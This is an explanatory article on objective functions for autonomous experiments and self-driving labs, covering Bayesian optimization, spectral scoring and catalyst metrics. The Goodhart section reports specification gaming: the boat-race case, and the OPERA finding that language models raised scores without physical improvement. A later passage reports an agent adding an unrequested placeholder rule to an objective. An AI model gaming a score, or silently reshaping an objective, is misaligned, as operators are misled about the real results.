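# Designing the objective function for an autonomous experiment

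## Closed-loop experiments and the number they optimize

In an autonomous experimental campaign, software chooses each new experiment based on earlier results. Chemists run such campaigns to tune reactions, materials scientists to grow thin films and carbon nanotubes, and microscopists to decide where on a sample to take the next spectrum. When automated equipment also prepares and measures the samples, the setup is called a self-driving laboratory. People set the aim and give it to the software as an objective function, a rule that assigns each experiment a number (sometimes several) for the software to raise or lower.

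Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026) remark in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* that defining the objective is sometimes more important than choosing the algorithm, because the algorithm can only optimize the quantity it receives. If that quantity is badly chosen, the experiment produces samples that score well but are not what the researchers wanted.

### One turn of the loop

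Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, built a campaign simple enough to follow step by step. The task was to mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water until the mixture absorbed light in the same way as a target mixture. One turn went like this:

1. The software set the conditions, x: four volumes adding up to 250 microlitres.
2. A robot pipetted the four liquids into one well of a plate and mixed them.
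3. A plate reader measured how strongly the liquid absorbed light at 400, 600 and 700 nanometres.
4. The software computed a score, y, from the distance between those three readings and the target's.
5. It refitted a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of untried mixtures, to all the results so far.
6. An acquisition function, which ranks candidate experiments by the surrogate's predictions, picked the next x.

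This cycle is Bayesian optimization. The textbook version fits a single surrogate directly to the score, but Qin and colleagues fitted one per wavelength and calculated the error from the three predictions. They first fitted the surrogates to 12 random mixtures, and the loop then chose the next 36, all in about four hours. It matched two of the three targets to within the reader's measurement error, at the 21st and 34th mixtures, and never matched the third.

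The same team also let a language model, Claude Opus 5, choose the mixtures. It matched all three targets, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures, but the comparison is weak because each method ran only one campaign per target. The team labelled the quantities only x and y in the prompt, so the model was not told that the task involved colour. A Bayesian optimizer likewise has only a list of settings and a list of numbers, unless somebody builds in what else the scientists know about the experiment.

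### Choosing the next experiment

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which keeps a family of curves instead of fitting a single one and gives more weight to those that agree with the measurements. At any untried setting, the mean of these curves, μ, is the prediction, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how widely they spread. σ is small near measured points and larger far from them, where μ returns to a baseline set beforehand.

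The kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the results at two settings are correlated, determines which settings count as close. Its most important parameter is the length scale, which sets how quickly that correlation fades as the settings move apart. Films grown at temperatures a few degrees apart are probably similar, while films grown hundreds of degrees apart may have little in common. The software normally estimates the length scale from the data, but the estimate is unreliable when there are only a dozen points.

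Expected improvement is a common acquisition function. It credits a candidate with the amount by which it would beat the best score so far, y_best, averaged over everything the surrogate still allows, and it counts a shortfall as zero:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − y_best)]

Here f(x) is the true response at x. When the prediction follows a normal distribution, the average works out to

EI(x) = (μ − y_best) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − y_best) / σ,

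where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of falling below z.

Suppose the best score so far is 80. Candidate A has a predicted score of 82 with a standard deviation of 2, and candidate B has a predicted score of 75 with a standard deviation of 15. For A, z is 1 and the expected improvement is 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 = 2.17. For B, z is −0.33 and the expected improvement is −5 × 0.369 + 15 × 0.377 = 3.81. The loop runs B because its score is uncertain enough that it could be far above 80. The method thus balances refining what already looks good against trying what is still unknown.

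### Aim, data and score

The aim of the dye campaign was to make a liquid with the target's absorbance spectrum. The data were three absorbances per well, and the score was the error computed from them. Only the score determines which mixture counts as better, and it can fail to reflect the aim in more than one way.

The instrument limits how well the data can reflect an experiment's aim, because it records some properties of a sample and misses others. Qin and colleagues' reader had three filters, so a mixture could in principle match the target at all three measured wavelengths and still have a different spectrum. The reader could not tell such mixtures, called metamers, from the target. It took no reading between 400 and 600 nanometres, which includes the green light that red dyes mostly absorb. The team acknowledge this and used the filters they had, which is reasonable for a test bed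 but would be less so for a paint manufacturer.

The sample may also differ from the one the software ordered. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the commanded condition from the realized one and from what the instrument observed. If a pipette delivers too little, even an accurate reading is attached to the wrong recipe. The paper also points out that a badly executed experiment and a badly chosen one both lower a single score, so you can't tell from the score alone whether to fix the execution or the choice of experiment.

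When the raw data are a spectrum or an image, a procedure called a scalarizer reduces them to a single score, and the search cannot use any information the scalarizer discards. In *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, Kalinin (2026) worked with electron energy-loss spectra, which show how much energy a beam of electrons loses as it passes through a sample. His score was the intensity summed between 0.52 and 0.70 electronvolts. Summing between 0.8 and 1.0 electronvolts instead gives a different map of the same specimen, with high points in different places, and Kalinin treats this as a different scientific objective. The choice of band depends on the question the experiment is meant to answer and cannot be determined from the spectra alone.

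In a live campaign, it is hard to tell how far the score has drifted from the aim because the aim itself is not available as a number, but a simulation can provide one. In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had language models run three kinds of optical experiment on digital twins, which are simulated versions of the instruments. The models received a performance score after each step, but the team withheld a physical reference and later used it to check whether the result had really improved. When the models had only the score to guide them, 23.6% of decisions raised the score without any physical improvement. The share rose to 39.0% when the instructions told the models to prioritize the score. In the beam-shaping task, for instance, the score did not fully account for stray light, so it could rise while light moved outside the intended region.

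Adding separate readings of the physical conditions that the score left out cut the two figures to 0.9% and 1.9%. These rates come from language models on simulated instruments, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages from a Gaussian process on a real instrument. But a different optimizer would not have supplied the information missing from the score.

### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

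Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In machine learning, this takes the form of specification gaming, where a system meets the stated objective without achieving the intended result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from a boat-racing video game. The developers trained a program to score points, assuming that points would reflect finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and it averaged 20% more points than human players without completing the course. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023), a paper on automated electron microscopy, raises the same worry, using the machine-learning term "reward hacking" for pursuing a nominally correct reward that misses the experiment's objective.

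Optimizing a measure can fail without any deliberate gaming. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model in which the measure is the goal plus an error. Selecting the cases with the highest measure therefore selects partly for the goal and partly for the error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a sample that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above average on the goal. A higher score still predicts a better sample. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, large errors are much more common, and among the very highest scores a higher score goes with a worse result.

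This model assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful in a laboratory, where the settings that change the sample often also change the quality of the measurement. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence doesn't qualitatively change the result when large values are rare in both the goal and the error. They also constructed an example with heavy-tailed errors in which optimizing the measure too far does harm.

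Scientists tend to trust a measure because it has tracked quality in the samples they have already made, but an optimizer is designed to search beyond those samples. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, uses the term "extremal Goodhart" for cases where strong optimization reaches a region in which the old correlation no longer holds. Weak optimization may not reveal the problem, so a measure that worked well in a short pilot run can still fail in a long campaign.

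In the earlier example, expected improvement can lead the loop towards a faulty measurement. Suppose an instrument fault gives one sample a score of 95. The surrogate now predicts high scores for neighbouring settings, say 92 with a standard deviation of 5 for a nearby candidate C. Candidates A and B are far away, so their predictions stay the same. With 95 as the best score, expected improvement falls to practically zero for A and 0.64 for B, and is 0.84 for C. The loop therefore runs C, as it would if the 95 were real.

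If the fault was a one-off, the result at C will probably be ordinary and the search will move on. A fault that recurs at those settings is worse, because repeating the measurement doesn't remove it. In the standard model, each reading is the true response plus random noise that averages zero, so repeated measurements average out only the noise. The surrogate fits the recurring error as part of the material's response, and each new sample in the region lowers the uncertainty of its prediction there.

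The crowding is easy to see in real campaigns. In *Autonomous Experiments in Scanning Probe Microscopy and Spectroscopy* (2020), a fine-tipped microscope measured hysteresis loops at points on a ferroelectric material, and the optimizer maximized the loop area. After 30 to 40 steps, it had found three separate regions of high loop area and was avoiding a large domain with a weak response. A full map of the sample showed the same three clusters, so the high readings there were real. The campaign worked as intended, but it would have concentrated just as readily on an artefact that produced equally high readings.

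### Who writes the objective

People set the aim of an autonomous experiment. Xu and colleagues' review of embodied AI treats the aim as an input from a person or an institution and leaves it off its list of decisions that a laboratory can delegate to machines. Turning the aim into a number is a separate job. Kalinin, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022), in *Microscopy is All You Need*, listed a ready supply of domain-specific rewards as one reason to develop machine learning on microscopes. *Rewards-based image analysis in microscopy* (2025) makes the job sound like more work, because it says that most reward functions fit only one task and that designing them takes domain knowledge and repeated refinement to avoid unintended outcomes.

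Part of the objective comes from software that wasn't written for the campaign. In *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments*, Harris, Vasudevan and Liu (2024) used find_peaks, a general-purpose function from the SciPy library, to reduce each spectrum of emitted light to the wavelength of its tallest peak. Two materials received almost the same score, 415 and 418 nanometres, although their spectra had different shapes and pointed to different physics. The choice of library function had determined which materials counted as similar. The boat race went wrong in much the same way, because using the game's own points as the reward was the convention.

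Language-model agents now write objective functions too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that these agents increasingly serve as the interface to laboratory software, and the 2025 paper on image analysis proposed that they generate and tune reward functions from a user's description. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that does this on real equipment. Asked to make a chemical reaction greener as well as higher-yielding, the agent invented a "green score" that penalized catalyst loading, two reagents and the dose of light. It did this without being given a formula, and its score resembled those that operators had designed by hand for earlier campaigns.

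The green score is sensible, but the agent computed it from the settings alone, without measuring waste. The most frugal conditions scored the maximum of 100 but gave a 15.2% yield. This did little harm because yield was a second objective and the operator could look at both. Another choice was less visible, in a separate campaign that measured how droplets sit on a surface. The agent's script recorded every failed evaluation as a contact angle of 180 degrees, far from the target of 65, although nobody had asked for that rule. The rule became part of the objective because the surrogate treated these placeholders as real results.

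## Turning a spectrum or an image into one number

A plate reader that scans from 400 to 900 nanometres in steps of 5 returns 101 readings per sample, and a microscope camera can return millions of pixels. The scalarizer has to reduce this data to one value, or at most a few. For spectra, it usually computes a figure of merit, a quantity such as peak height that represents the sample's quality.

Six common figures of merit keep different parts of the measurement. Full width at half maximum (FWHM) is the width of a peak at half its height.

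| Figure of merit | What it measures | What it ignores | What an optimizer may favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak height | Signal at the strongest wavelength | Width, colour and every other wavelength | More material in the beam |
| Integrated area | Total signal in a chosen band | How the signal is spread within the band | Broad peaks, extra peaks, a raised background |
| Peak position | Wavelength or energy of the maximum | Brightness, width, smaller peaks | Dim samples whose maximum is on target |
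| FWHM | Spread of the main peak | Brightness, and separate features below half height | Faint, narrow peaks |
| Quantum yield | Photons emitted per photon absorbed | Amount of product, colour, width | Dilute samples, where absorption is hard to measure |
| Distance to a reference spectrum | Overall mismatch with a known target | Which feature causes the mismatch | Copies of the reference, even where something better exists |

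Peak position tracks the band gap, the energy step in a semiconductor that largely sets the colour of its light. The FWHM of an emission peak, or linewidth, is a common measure of uniformity in quantum dots. These are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across whose colour depends on their size, so a mixture of sizes emits a mixture of colours. Height and area are easy to extract, but both also rise with lamp power, exposure time and the amount of material, so they can only rank samples measured in the same way.

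### Three recipes and three winners

Photoluminescence is the light a material gives off after absorbing light. Suppose three recipes for a green emitter give the photoluminescence peaks below, with invented numbers.

| Recipe | Peak position (nm) | Height | FWHM (nm) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 520 | 900 | 20 | 19,160 |
| B | 520 | 700 | 35 | 26,080 |
| C | 533 | 1,000 | 24 | 25,550 |

The areas assume Gaussian peaks, for which

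area = √(π / (4 ln 2)) × height × FWHM ≈ 1.0645 × height × FWHM.

C ranks first by height, B by area and A by linewidth. By peak position, A and B tie if the target is 520 nanometres, and C ranks first if the target is 533. A display maker who needs a pure green would probably want A, while someone who only needs the most light might prefer B. But B's area is only 2% larger than C's, so a second measurement could reverse their order.

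Any of the three samples could have the highest quantum yield, because yield also depends on how much light each sample absorbed. If A absorbed half as much as the other two, it would have the highest yield despite having the smallest area.

The choice matters more in a live campaign than in a ranking of three finished samples, because the optimizer goes on to search around the highest-scoring sample. Doubling a peak's width increases its area as much as doubling its height does. If the peak is easier to broaden (by mixing particle sizes, say) than to brighten, a search that maximizes area will tend to broaden it. A designer who cares about several of these properties can convert each to a desirability score and combine the scores, but the software first has to extract the properties correctly.

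### Where peak-finding code fails

SciPy's find_peaks, which gave two different materials almost the same value in Harris and colleagues' example, finds local maxima, which are points higher than their neighbours on both sides. The user can filter these by height, width and other properties. Real spectra are often more complicated than three Gaussians. They may have a shoulder, which is a bulge on the side of a peak where the curve flattens without rising again. In a smooth spectrum, a shoulder contains no local maximum, so no filter setting will recover it. The function does list a separate second peak, but a scalarizer that keeps only the tallest peak discards it.

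Harris and colleagues showed both failures on test spectra taken from HybriD3, a materials database, rather than from a campaign. These were photoluminescence spectra of hybrid organic-inorganic compounds. The function worked well on two spectra with a single dominant peak. In others it missed a broad second peak beyond 400 nanometres, a strong asymmetry and several shoulders. It gave similar scores to the asymmetric spectrum (415 nanometres) and to one with a shoulder (418 nanometres). The team trace such features to effects that include light from organic ligands and from self-trapped excitons, which are electron-hole pairs held in place by the distortion they cause in the crystal. Somebody tuning the band gap would want to know about these effects.

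The reported number can misrepresent the material. Suppose a sample contains two emitters of equal height, at 512 and 528 nanometres, each with a FWHM of 20 nanometres. Two equal Gaussians merge into a single maximum when they are less than about 0.85 of their FWHM apart, which is 17 nanometres here. The code therefore reports one peak at 520 nanometres, where neither emitter peaks. The combined width of about 32 nanometres would reveal the mixture, but only if the score includes width.

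Linewidth can also miss a second emission band. A spectrum might have a peak at 520 nanometres with a FWHM of 20 nanometres, and a broad band at 600 nanometres with 40% of the peak's height and a FWHM of 80 nanometres. The broad band barely changes the height, position or width of the main peak, but it accounts for about 62% of the emitted light. A scalarizer based on any of those three figures would still rate the sample as a good green emitter.

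Keeping only the tallest peak can also make the score jump. If peaks at 415 and 520 nanometres are nearly equal, a change of a few per cent in the height of either one can move the reported position by 105 nanometres. The surrogate then has to fit an abrupt change in the score even though the material changed gradually.

Harris and colleagues point out that maximum intensity has the opposite weakness, because it gives the same value to equally tall peaks at different frequencies. Noise also biases it upwards. In 500 channels of pure random noise with a standard deviation of 10 counts, the highest reading is typically about 30 counts above the baseline, so a blank sample gets a positive score.

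Some of these failures are easy to fix once somebody has seen them. A designer can restrict the search to the expected band, or fit a peak shape and check what the fit leaves unexplained. Adding peak symmetry to the score helps with shoulders. *Synthesizer*, a paper on perovskite nanocrystals, describes earlier work in which the same researchers optimized thin perovskite platelets for peak symmetry and narrowness. But these fixes only cover failures that somebody anticipated. Harris and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to write a scalarizer that captures every known phenomenon, let alone unknown ones, so they propose a second surrogate that steers the search away from spectra the scalarizer handles badly.

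### Brightness as the only target

In *Bayesian Optimization for Controlled Chemical Vapor Deposition Growth of WS2*, Zhang, Tamura and colleagues grew single layers of tungsten disulphide, a semiconductor, and used mean photoluminescence intensity as the single number to maximize. They imaged five positions on each sample and averaged the intensity. The search space contained 10,000 combinations of temperature, two gas flows and the concentration of the tungsten source.

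The first sample, grown at randomly chosen settings, averaged 155.3 counts. The best sample came in round 7 and was 86.6% brighter, at about 290 counts. The team stopped after round 13. The percentage depends partly on luck, because it would have been smaller if the first sample had been brighter.

Intensity was a reasonable choice for this material. Tungsten disulphide emits strongly as a single layer and much more weakly in stacks of several layers, so growth beyond one layer lowered the score. The team also checked the first and best samples with Raman spectroscopy, which identifies a material by its vibrations, and found the bands typical of a single layer in both.

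It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from crystal quality and how much from quantity. Zhang and colleagues argue that an average reflects quality rather than quantity. But they also report that the improvement looked smaller in the images than in spectra taken from typical crystals, and they suspect this is because the images included darker regions around the crystals. If so, the score depends partly on how much of the view the crystals cover. Ignoring background light, an image where crystals give 1,000 counts and cover 20% of the view has the same average as one where they give 500 counts and cover 40%.

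The most important setting in their analysis was the concentration of the tungsten source, and higher concentrations tended to go with brighter samples. Either better crystal quality or greater coverage could explain this. Quality probably improved, since the spectra of typical crystals also became brighter, but we can't tell by how much from the mean. Measuring brightness only inside the crystals and recording coverage as a separate number would have distinguished the two effects.

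### Quantum yield, linewidth and colour together

Quantum yield is the light emitted divided by the light absorbed, so adding more of the same material doesn't raise it in principle. But when a sample absorbs very little, a small error in measured absorption can cause a large error in the yield. Suppose a dilute sample has a true yield of 60% and absorbs 2% of the light. If the instrument measures 1.5% instead, the calculated yield is 80%, which rewards an optimizer for staying with dilute samples.

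Concentrated samples are also hard to measure because little light gets through them. Epps, Bowen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Chemist*, made perovskite quantum dots in a stream of liquid. They squeezed the tubing at the measuring point until the light crossed only about 0.2 millimetres of liquid, which let them measure quantum yield without diluting the product.

Even an accurate quantum yield does not specify the colour of the emitted light. Physics World gives the highest quantum yield as an example of a goal for SmartDope, a self-driving laboratory for doped quantum dots. One proposed use of such dots is to convert ultraviolet light into wavelengths that solar cells absorb better, and a high yield at the wrong wavelength would do little to help with that.

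Epps and colleagues therefore optimized quantum yield, emission energy and linewidth together. If they had left one out, the algorithm could have favoured a dim dot of the right colour, a bright dot of the wrong colour, or a bright mixture of sizes centred on the target. The team set eleven target energies between 1.9 and 2.9 electronvolts and studied more than 1,400 reactions across eight optimization algorithms. Without earlier data, their preferred method came within 3 millielectronvolts of the targets on average. After they trained the model on 275 earlier experiments, the average error fell to 1 millielectronvolt, or about a fifth of a nanometre for green light, even though the starting chemicals came from a new batch.

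An ensemble of neural networks predicted the three figures separately, and the software then combined the predictions into a single value, Z. Qin and colleagues' dye campaign did something similar by fitting one surrogate per wavelength. Separate predictions let researchers reuse the same experiments for a new target colour. A model trained only on Z for a 2.2-electronvolt target would be of little help at 2.4, because every score depends on the target.

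Jha, Mukhin and colleagues (2025) used the same three numbers in *Programmable Light-Driven Color Tuning of Perovskite Quantum Dots*, a later paper from the same university. Their system maximizes quantum yield and minimizes linewidth at the emission wavelength the user chooses.

*Multiobjective Platform for Autonomous Property Targeting and Optimization* (2025), from the University of Sussex, reports quantum-dot campaigns with one, two and three objectives, drawn from brightness, spread of particle size, band gap and particle diameter. In the three-objective campaign, the system targeted a chosen diameter and band gap while keeping the spread of sizes small. It could target diameter and band gap independently by changing reaction conditions and halide content.

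The Sussex team inferred both quantities from absorption spectra. This requires only one kind of measurement, but the position of one absorption peak can't separate the two, because a dot's size and its halide content both shift the peak. The analysis needs more information from the spectrum or a model of how size affects it. An error in that model could make both objectives wrong, even though they appear to be separate.

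### Matching a whole spectrum

When researchers know which spectrum they want, they can score each sample by how far its spectrum is from the target rather than by individual peaks. Kumacheva (2023) describes a self-driving laboratory that targeted the spectroscopic properties of metal nanoparticles and obtained particles of designated shapes, including gold tetrapods, which nobody had previously made by that type of reaction.

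The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two spectra at every wavelength. Mean squared error is also common and ranks samples in the same order. If the target is a peak at 520 nanometres with a height of 1,000 and a FWHM of 20 nanometres, sampled every nanometre, the distances for the invented recipes are about 390 for A, 1,440 for B and 3,590 for C. An empty sample, with no signal, has a distance of 3,880.

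So C scores little better than a blank, even though its peak is bright, fairly narrow and only 13 nanometres from the target. If the peak were at 535 nanometres, C would score worse than the blank, because the distance counts the missing light at 520 and the unwanted light at 535 as separate errors. An optimizer using this score could move away from a nearly correct recipe towards one that makes nothing.

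Another option, cosine similarity, multiplies the two spectra wavelength by wavelength, adds up the products and divides by the overall size of each spectrum, so only shape counts. A, B and C score 1.00, 0.93 and 0.61. Recipe A diluted tenfold also scores 1.00, which is fine if concentration doesn't matter but risky if the signal becomes too weak to measure. A designer can guard against that by multiplying the similarity by a factor that drops when the strongest reading leaves the detector's reliable range.

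Neither measure has any notion of a peak that has moved sideways. Vaddi, Chiang and Pozzo (2022), in *Autonomous retrosynthesis of gold nanoparticles via spectral shape matching*, used one that does, the amplitude–phase distance. The software stretches and compresses the wavelength axis of one spectrum until its features line up as well as possible with those of the other. The axis may not fold back on itself and its ends stay fixed. Whatever mismatch remains after alignment is the amplitude distance, d_a. The phase distance, d_p, measures how much warping the alignment needed:

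d = d_a + d_p, with d_p = arccos ∫₀¹ √γ′(t) dt.

Here t is wavelength rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and γ is the warping. If the peaks already line up, γ(t) = t, so the integral is 1 and the phase distance is zero. The software aligns a slope-based transform of each spectrum, because aligning raw intensities can shrink mismatched parts of a curve to almost nothing.

Vaddi and colleagues compared the measures on simulated Gaussian peaks. The target peak was at 3 on an arbitrary axis, with a width parameter of 0.5. The numbers can be compared only within a column.

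| Peak compared with the target | Euclidean distance | Amplitude–phase distance |
|---|---|---|
| At −2, width 0.5 | 3.34 | 0.55 |
| At −3, width 0.5 | 3.34 | 0.62 |
| At −2, width 0.8 | 3.01 | 0.57 |

Euclidean distance doesn't distinguish the peak at −2 from the farther one at −3, because neither overlaps the target. It also ranks the peak with the wrong width higher. All the peaks have the same area, so this broader peak is lower and its squared differences from the target are smaller. The amplitude–phase distance ranks the closer peak of the correct width first.

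The choice of distance measure affects the search as well as the ranking. Away from the target, Euclidean distance is almost flat, so early results give the surrogate little information about which direction to search, whereas the amplitude–phase distance falls steadily as the peak approaches the target. In ten simulated campaigns with each measure, the amplitude–phase version settled after about 10 batches of four samples, while the version based on mean squared error hadn't settled after 16.

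The difference was subtler in a real experiment. Vaddi and colleagues made a sample of gold nanorods, recorded its absorption spectrum and used an optimizer to try to reproduce that spectrum by adjusting the concentrations of silver nitrate and ascorbic acid. Each campaign consisted of seven batches of four samples. The two distance measures led to similarly good matches, but their surrogate models differed in how they related the concentrations to the distance from the target spectrum.

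The team then sampled the whole range on a coarse grid and found three regions, one with rods, one with spheres and one with no nanostructures. The amplitude–phase surrogate had a broad plateau over the rod region. The Euclidean surrogate had a sharp spike near the target and fell steeply even among other rods, and the campaign that used Euclidean distance took more of its samples close to the target. Vaddi and colleagues conclude that the amplitude–phase distance gives a better map of where rods form, while Euclidean distance may suit telling one rod from another.

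That is sensible advice, but it comes from one campaign per measure, with two adjustable settings and a target the team already knew they could make. The spike may also be a risk in larger searches, since a campaign that never samples near it has little to guide it there. Instead of equal weights, Vaddi and colleagues suggest giving the phase term more weight when particle size matters more than concentration, because size shifts the peak. *Autonomous phase mapping of gold nanoparticles synthesis* treats mapping the regions and reaching a target structure as two separate tasks, which makes the choice between them explicit.

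A sample can match the target spectrum perfectly without containing the intended particles. For example, the main absorption peak of a flat silver prism depends largely on the ratio of its edge length to its thickness, so a larger, thicker prism can have a similar spectrum to a smaller, thinner one. Intensity is also ambiguous because it depends on concentration, the spread of particle sizes, the solvent and the particles' surface chemistry. If the aim is a particular shape, somebody still has to look at some of the particles under an electron microscope.

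### Scores from images

Turning an image into a number usually takes several processing steps, such as removing noise, finding objects, describing each one and sorting them into groups. Every step has settings that affect the result. *Rewards-based image analysis in microscopy* warns that people usually choose these settings by hand, which is slow and introduces their biases. The effect of a bad setting may not be visible until the final step.

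Finding atoms in an electron-microscope image is a fairly simple case. A standard method detects bright blobs and has four settings: the minimum and maximum blob size, a brightness threshold and the allowed overlap between blobs. The paper tunes these settings against two measures. One compares the number of detected atoms with an expected number, and the other counts detections that are too close together for the crystal lattice.

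The count alone would be a poor guide, because ten missed atoms and ten false ones cancel out. A threshold so strict that the software found only a few well-separated atoms would still pass the lattice check. Using both measures produced a set of compromises in which improving one measure made the other worse, so someone still had to choose a compromise.

The lattice check also assumes a regular lattice. That is reasonable for a good crystal, but in a campaign to find defects, the check could count the most interesting atoms as errors.

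Automation makes image scores harder to keep consistent. A human operator constantly adjusts the image corrections, but a neural network trained on one kind of image may lose accuracy when the images change, as they are likely to in a campaign that searches beyond familiar samples.

Some laboratories spread this risk over several instruments. AutoBot, Berkeley Lab's robotic system for making perovskite films, combines several kinds of measurement into a single score for film quality (Nanowerk, 2025). The system sampled less than 1% of the possible conditions (Molecular Foundry, 2025). Its results showed that good films can form at a relative humidity of 5 to 25%, which doesn't require strict control of the air.

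*Closed-Loop Perovskite Optimization via High-Throughput Optical Proxy Metrics* uses a score built from measurements to stand in for the efficiency and stability of a finished device. The researchers built the score after a first campaign of 300 samples that improved film quality. This brings the objective closer to what a solar-cell maker wants, but it also assumes that films with a high score will make good devices.

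## How a score can rise without a better result

Yield, the share of the starting material that ends up as product, is a standard measure of a chemical reaction, and chromatography usually measures it well. But a loop that maximizes yield will use more of an expensive catalyst, or let impurities build up, if that gains it another percentage point. The new recipe makes more product but may be worse for the chemist, because the score doesn't account for catalyst cost or impurities.

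### Costs left out of the score

Taylor, Pomberger and colleagues (2023) give an example from their own laboratory in *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization*. They ran 17 planned experiments on a reaction in which pyrrolidine, a small amine, is meant to replace one of two fluorine atoms on a larger molecule. More heat, more time and more pyrrolidine raised the yield to 93%. The same conditions also produced the most of an unwanted by-product, in which pyrrolidine had replaced both fluorines. The yield doesn't account for the work of separating the two products afterwards.

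*A self-driving lab for solution-processed electrochromic thin films* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a live campaign on films that change colour under a voltage. After a random first batch, the optimizer found settings that made the films absorb more light, but the area covered by defects also grew. The team could see this because defect area was their second objective. If they had scored the films on absorbance alone, the same results would have looked like an improvement.

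### Catalyst use and turnover number

Klavs Jensen's group at MIT put the cost of the catalyst into the score. *Suzuki–Miyaura cross-coupling optimization enabled by automated feedback* (Reizman, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes their work on a family of palladium-catalysed reactions that drug makers use to join two molecular fragments. A robot mixed each reaction as a 14-microlitre droplet and sent it through a heated tube to a chromatograph. The software chose one of eight catalysts, a temperature between 30 and 110 °C, a time between 1 and 10 minutes, and a catalyst loading between 0.5 and 2.5 mol% (moles of catalyst per 100 moles of starting material). The team ran four campaigns, each capped at 96 runs.

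A search for the highest yield could simply have raised the loading, as Taylor and colleagues point out in their account of the work. The team therefore maximized turnover number, the moles of product made per mole of catalyst:

turnover number = yield (%) / catalyst loading (mol%)

Turnover number used alone has the opposite problem, because a recipe can score well by using very little catalyst and making little product. In a hypothetical reaction whose rate is proportional to the amount of catalyst and to the remaining starting material, suppose 2 mol% catalyst gives a 90% yield in the time allowed, for a turnover number of 45. Cutting the catalyst to 0.5 mol% lowers the yield to 44% but raises the turnover number to 87.5. At 0.1 mol%, the yield is only 11% and the turnover number is 109.

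To prevent this, the team added a condition on yield:

maximize turnover number, subject to yield ≥ γ × maximum yield, with γ = 0.9.

Setting γ to 1 would make yield the only criterion, and setting it to 0 would leave turnover number unconstrained. *Supporting Information for “Suzuki-Miyaura Cross-Coupling Optimization Enabled by Automated Feedback”* (2016) reports the team's data for each run, so we can see which run of the first campaign each rule would pick. The three runs below used the same catalyst at 110 °C.

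| Run | Catalyst loading (mol%) | Yield (%) | Turnover number | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 2.508 | 98.7 | 39.4 | Highest yield |
| 10 | 0.512 | 43.4 | 84.7 | Highest turnover number |
| 79 | 1.106 | 92.8 | 83.9 | Highest turnover number with at least 90% of the top yield |

Run 10 had a turnover number about 1% higher than run 79's, although it converted less than half of the starting material into product. Run 87 used 2.3 times as much catalyst as run 79, and its yield was six percentage points higher.

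The software worked from fitted models instead of picking the best single run. The maximum yield predicted by the models was 91.1%, so the yield floor was 82.0%. The recommended recipe used 1.195 mol% of catalyst and had a predicted yield of 82% and a turnover number of 69. This yield was at the floor, so the yield condition limited how far the search could cut the catalyst.

Taylor and colleagues describe the condition as a yield above 90%, but the experiment used a relative floor. In the second campaign, which used less reactive starting materials, no run yielded more than 47.6%, and the reported optimum yielded 35%. An absolute floor of 90% would have ruled out every recipe. However, the relative floor accepts a poor reaction when nothing better is available.

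In a 2018 follow-up from the same group, *Optimum catalyst selection over continuous and discrete process variables*, Baumgartner, Coley and colleagues repeated each recommended recipe five times. The recipe for maximum yield used 2.5 mol% catalyst and averaged 92%. The constrained recipe used 1.3 mol% and averaged 90%. Using nearly twice the catalyst therefore raised the average yield by two percentage points, about the size of the scatter between repeats.

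### Ratios and rates that favour stopping early

Selectivity is another ratio with a denominator that can shrink. It is the share of the converted starting material that became the wanted product. Suppose, in a constructed case, that A turns into the product B and B turns into waste, both with rate constant k. With τ = kt for a reaction time t,

yield of B = τ · e^(−τ)

selectivity = τ / (e^τ − 1).

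The yield of B peaks at τ = 1, when 63% of A has reacted and 37% of the original A is present as B, a selectivity of 58%. At τ = 0.02, only 2% of A has reacted but the selectivity is 99%. An optimizer that maximizes selectivity will therefore converge on the shortest reaction time it can run.

The 99% is accurate because the product has had almost no time to turn into waste. Measurement error can inflate it further. Waste makes up about 0.02% of the material at that point, and if the chromatograph misses it, the measured selectivity would be 100%.

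Reporting conversion next to selectivity shows when high selectivity comes with a lot of unreacted starting material. Taylor and colleagues describe a study of a vanillin precursor that reached 90.5% selectivity at 78.4% conversion, a yield of about 71%. The chemists could recover and reuse the unreacted starting material.

Dividing yield by time creates the same incentive. In the constructed reaction, yield divided by τ is e^(−τ), which is highest at the start. Two of Reizman and colleagues' runs show the effect in real data, although nobody used yield per minute as the score. Run 67 lasted one minute and yielded 65.7%. Run 62 lasted 2.7 minutes, used slightly more of the same catalyst, and yielded 84.0%. Their scores would be 65.7 and 31.2 per minute, so the run that wasted more material would score about twice as high.

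A manufacturer might still prefer the short run. Space-time yield, the mass of product per volume of reactor per hour, is a common industrial target that makes sense when reactors are expensive and unreacted material is easy to recycle. But raising it can reduce purity. In a benzylation reaction that Taylor and colleagues review, an increase of 60 kilograms per cubic metre per hour came with a rise of roughly 10% in impurity. The researchers knew this because their campaign treated impurity as a second objective.

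### Signals that cross a fixed window

A score taken from a fixed band can change because the signal has moved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the score is the light emitted between 510 and 530 nanometres. One sample has a Gaussian peak at 540 nanometres with a FWHM of 20, so 12% of its light falls in the band. Another emits half as much light in total but peaks at 520, so 76% of its light falls in the band and it scores about three times as high.

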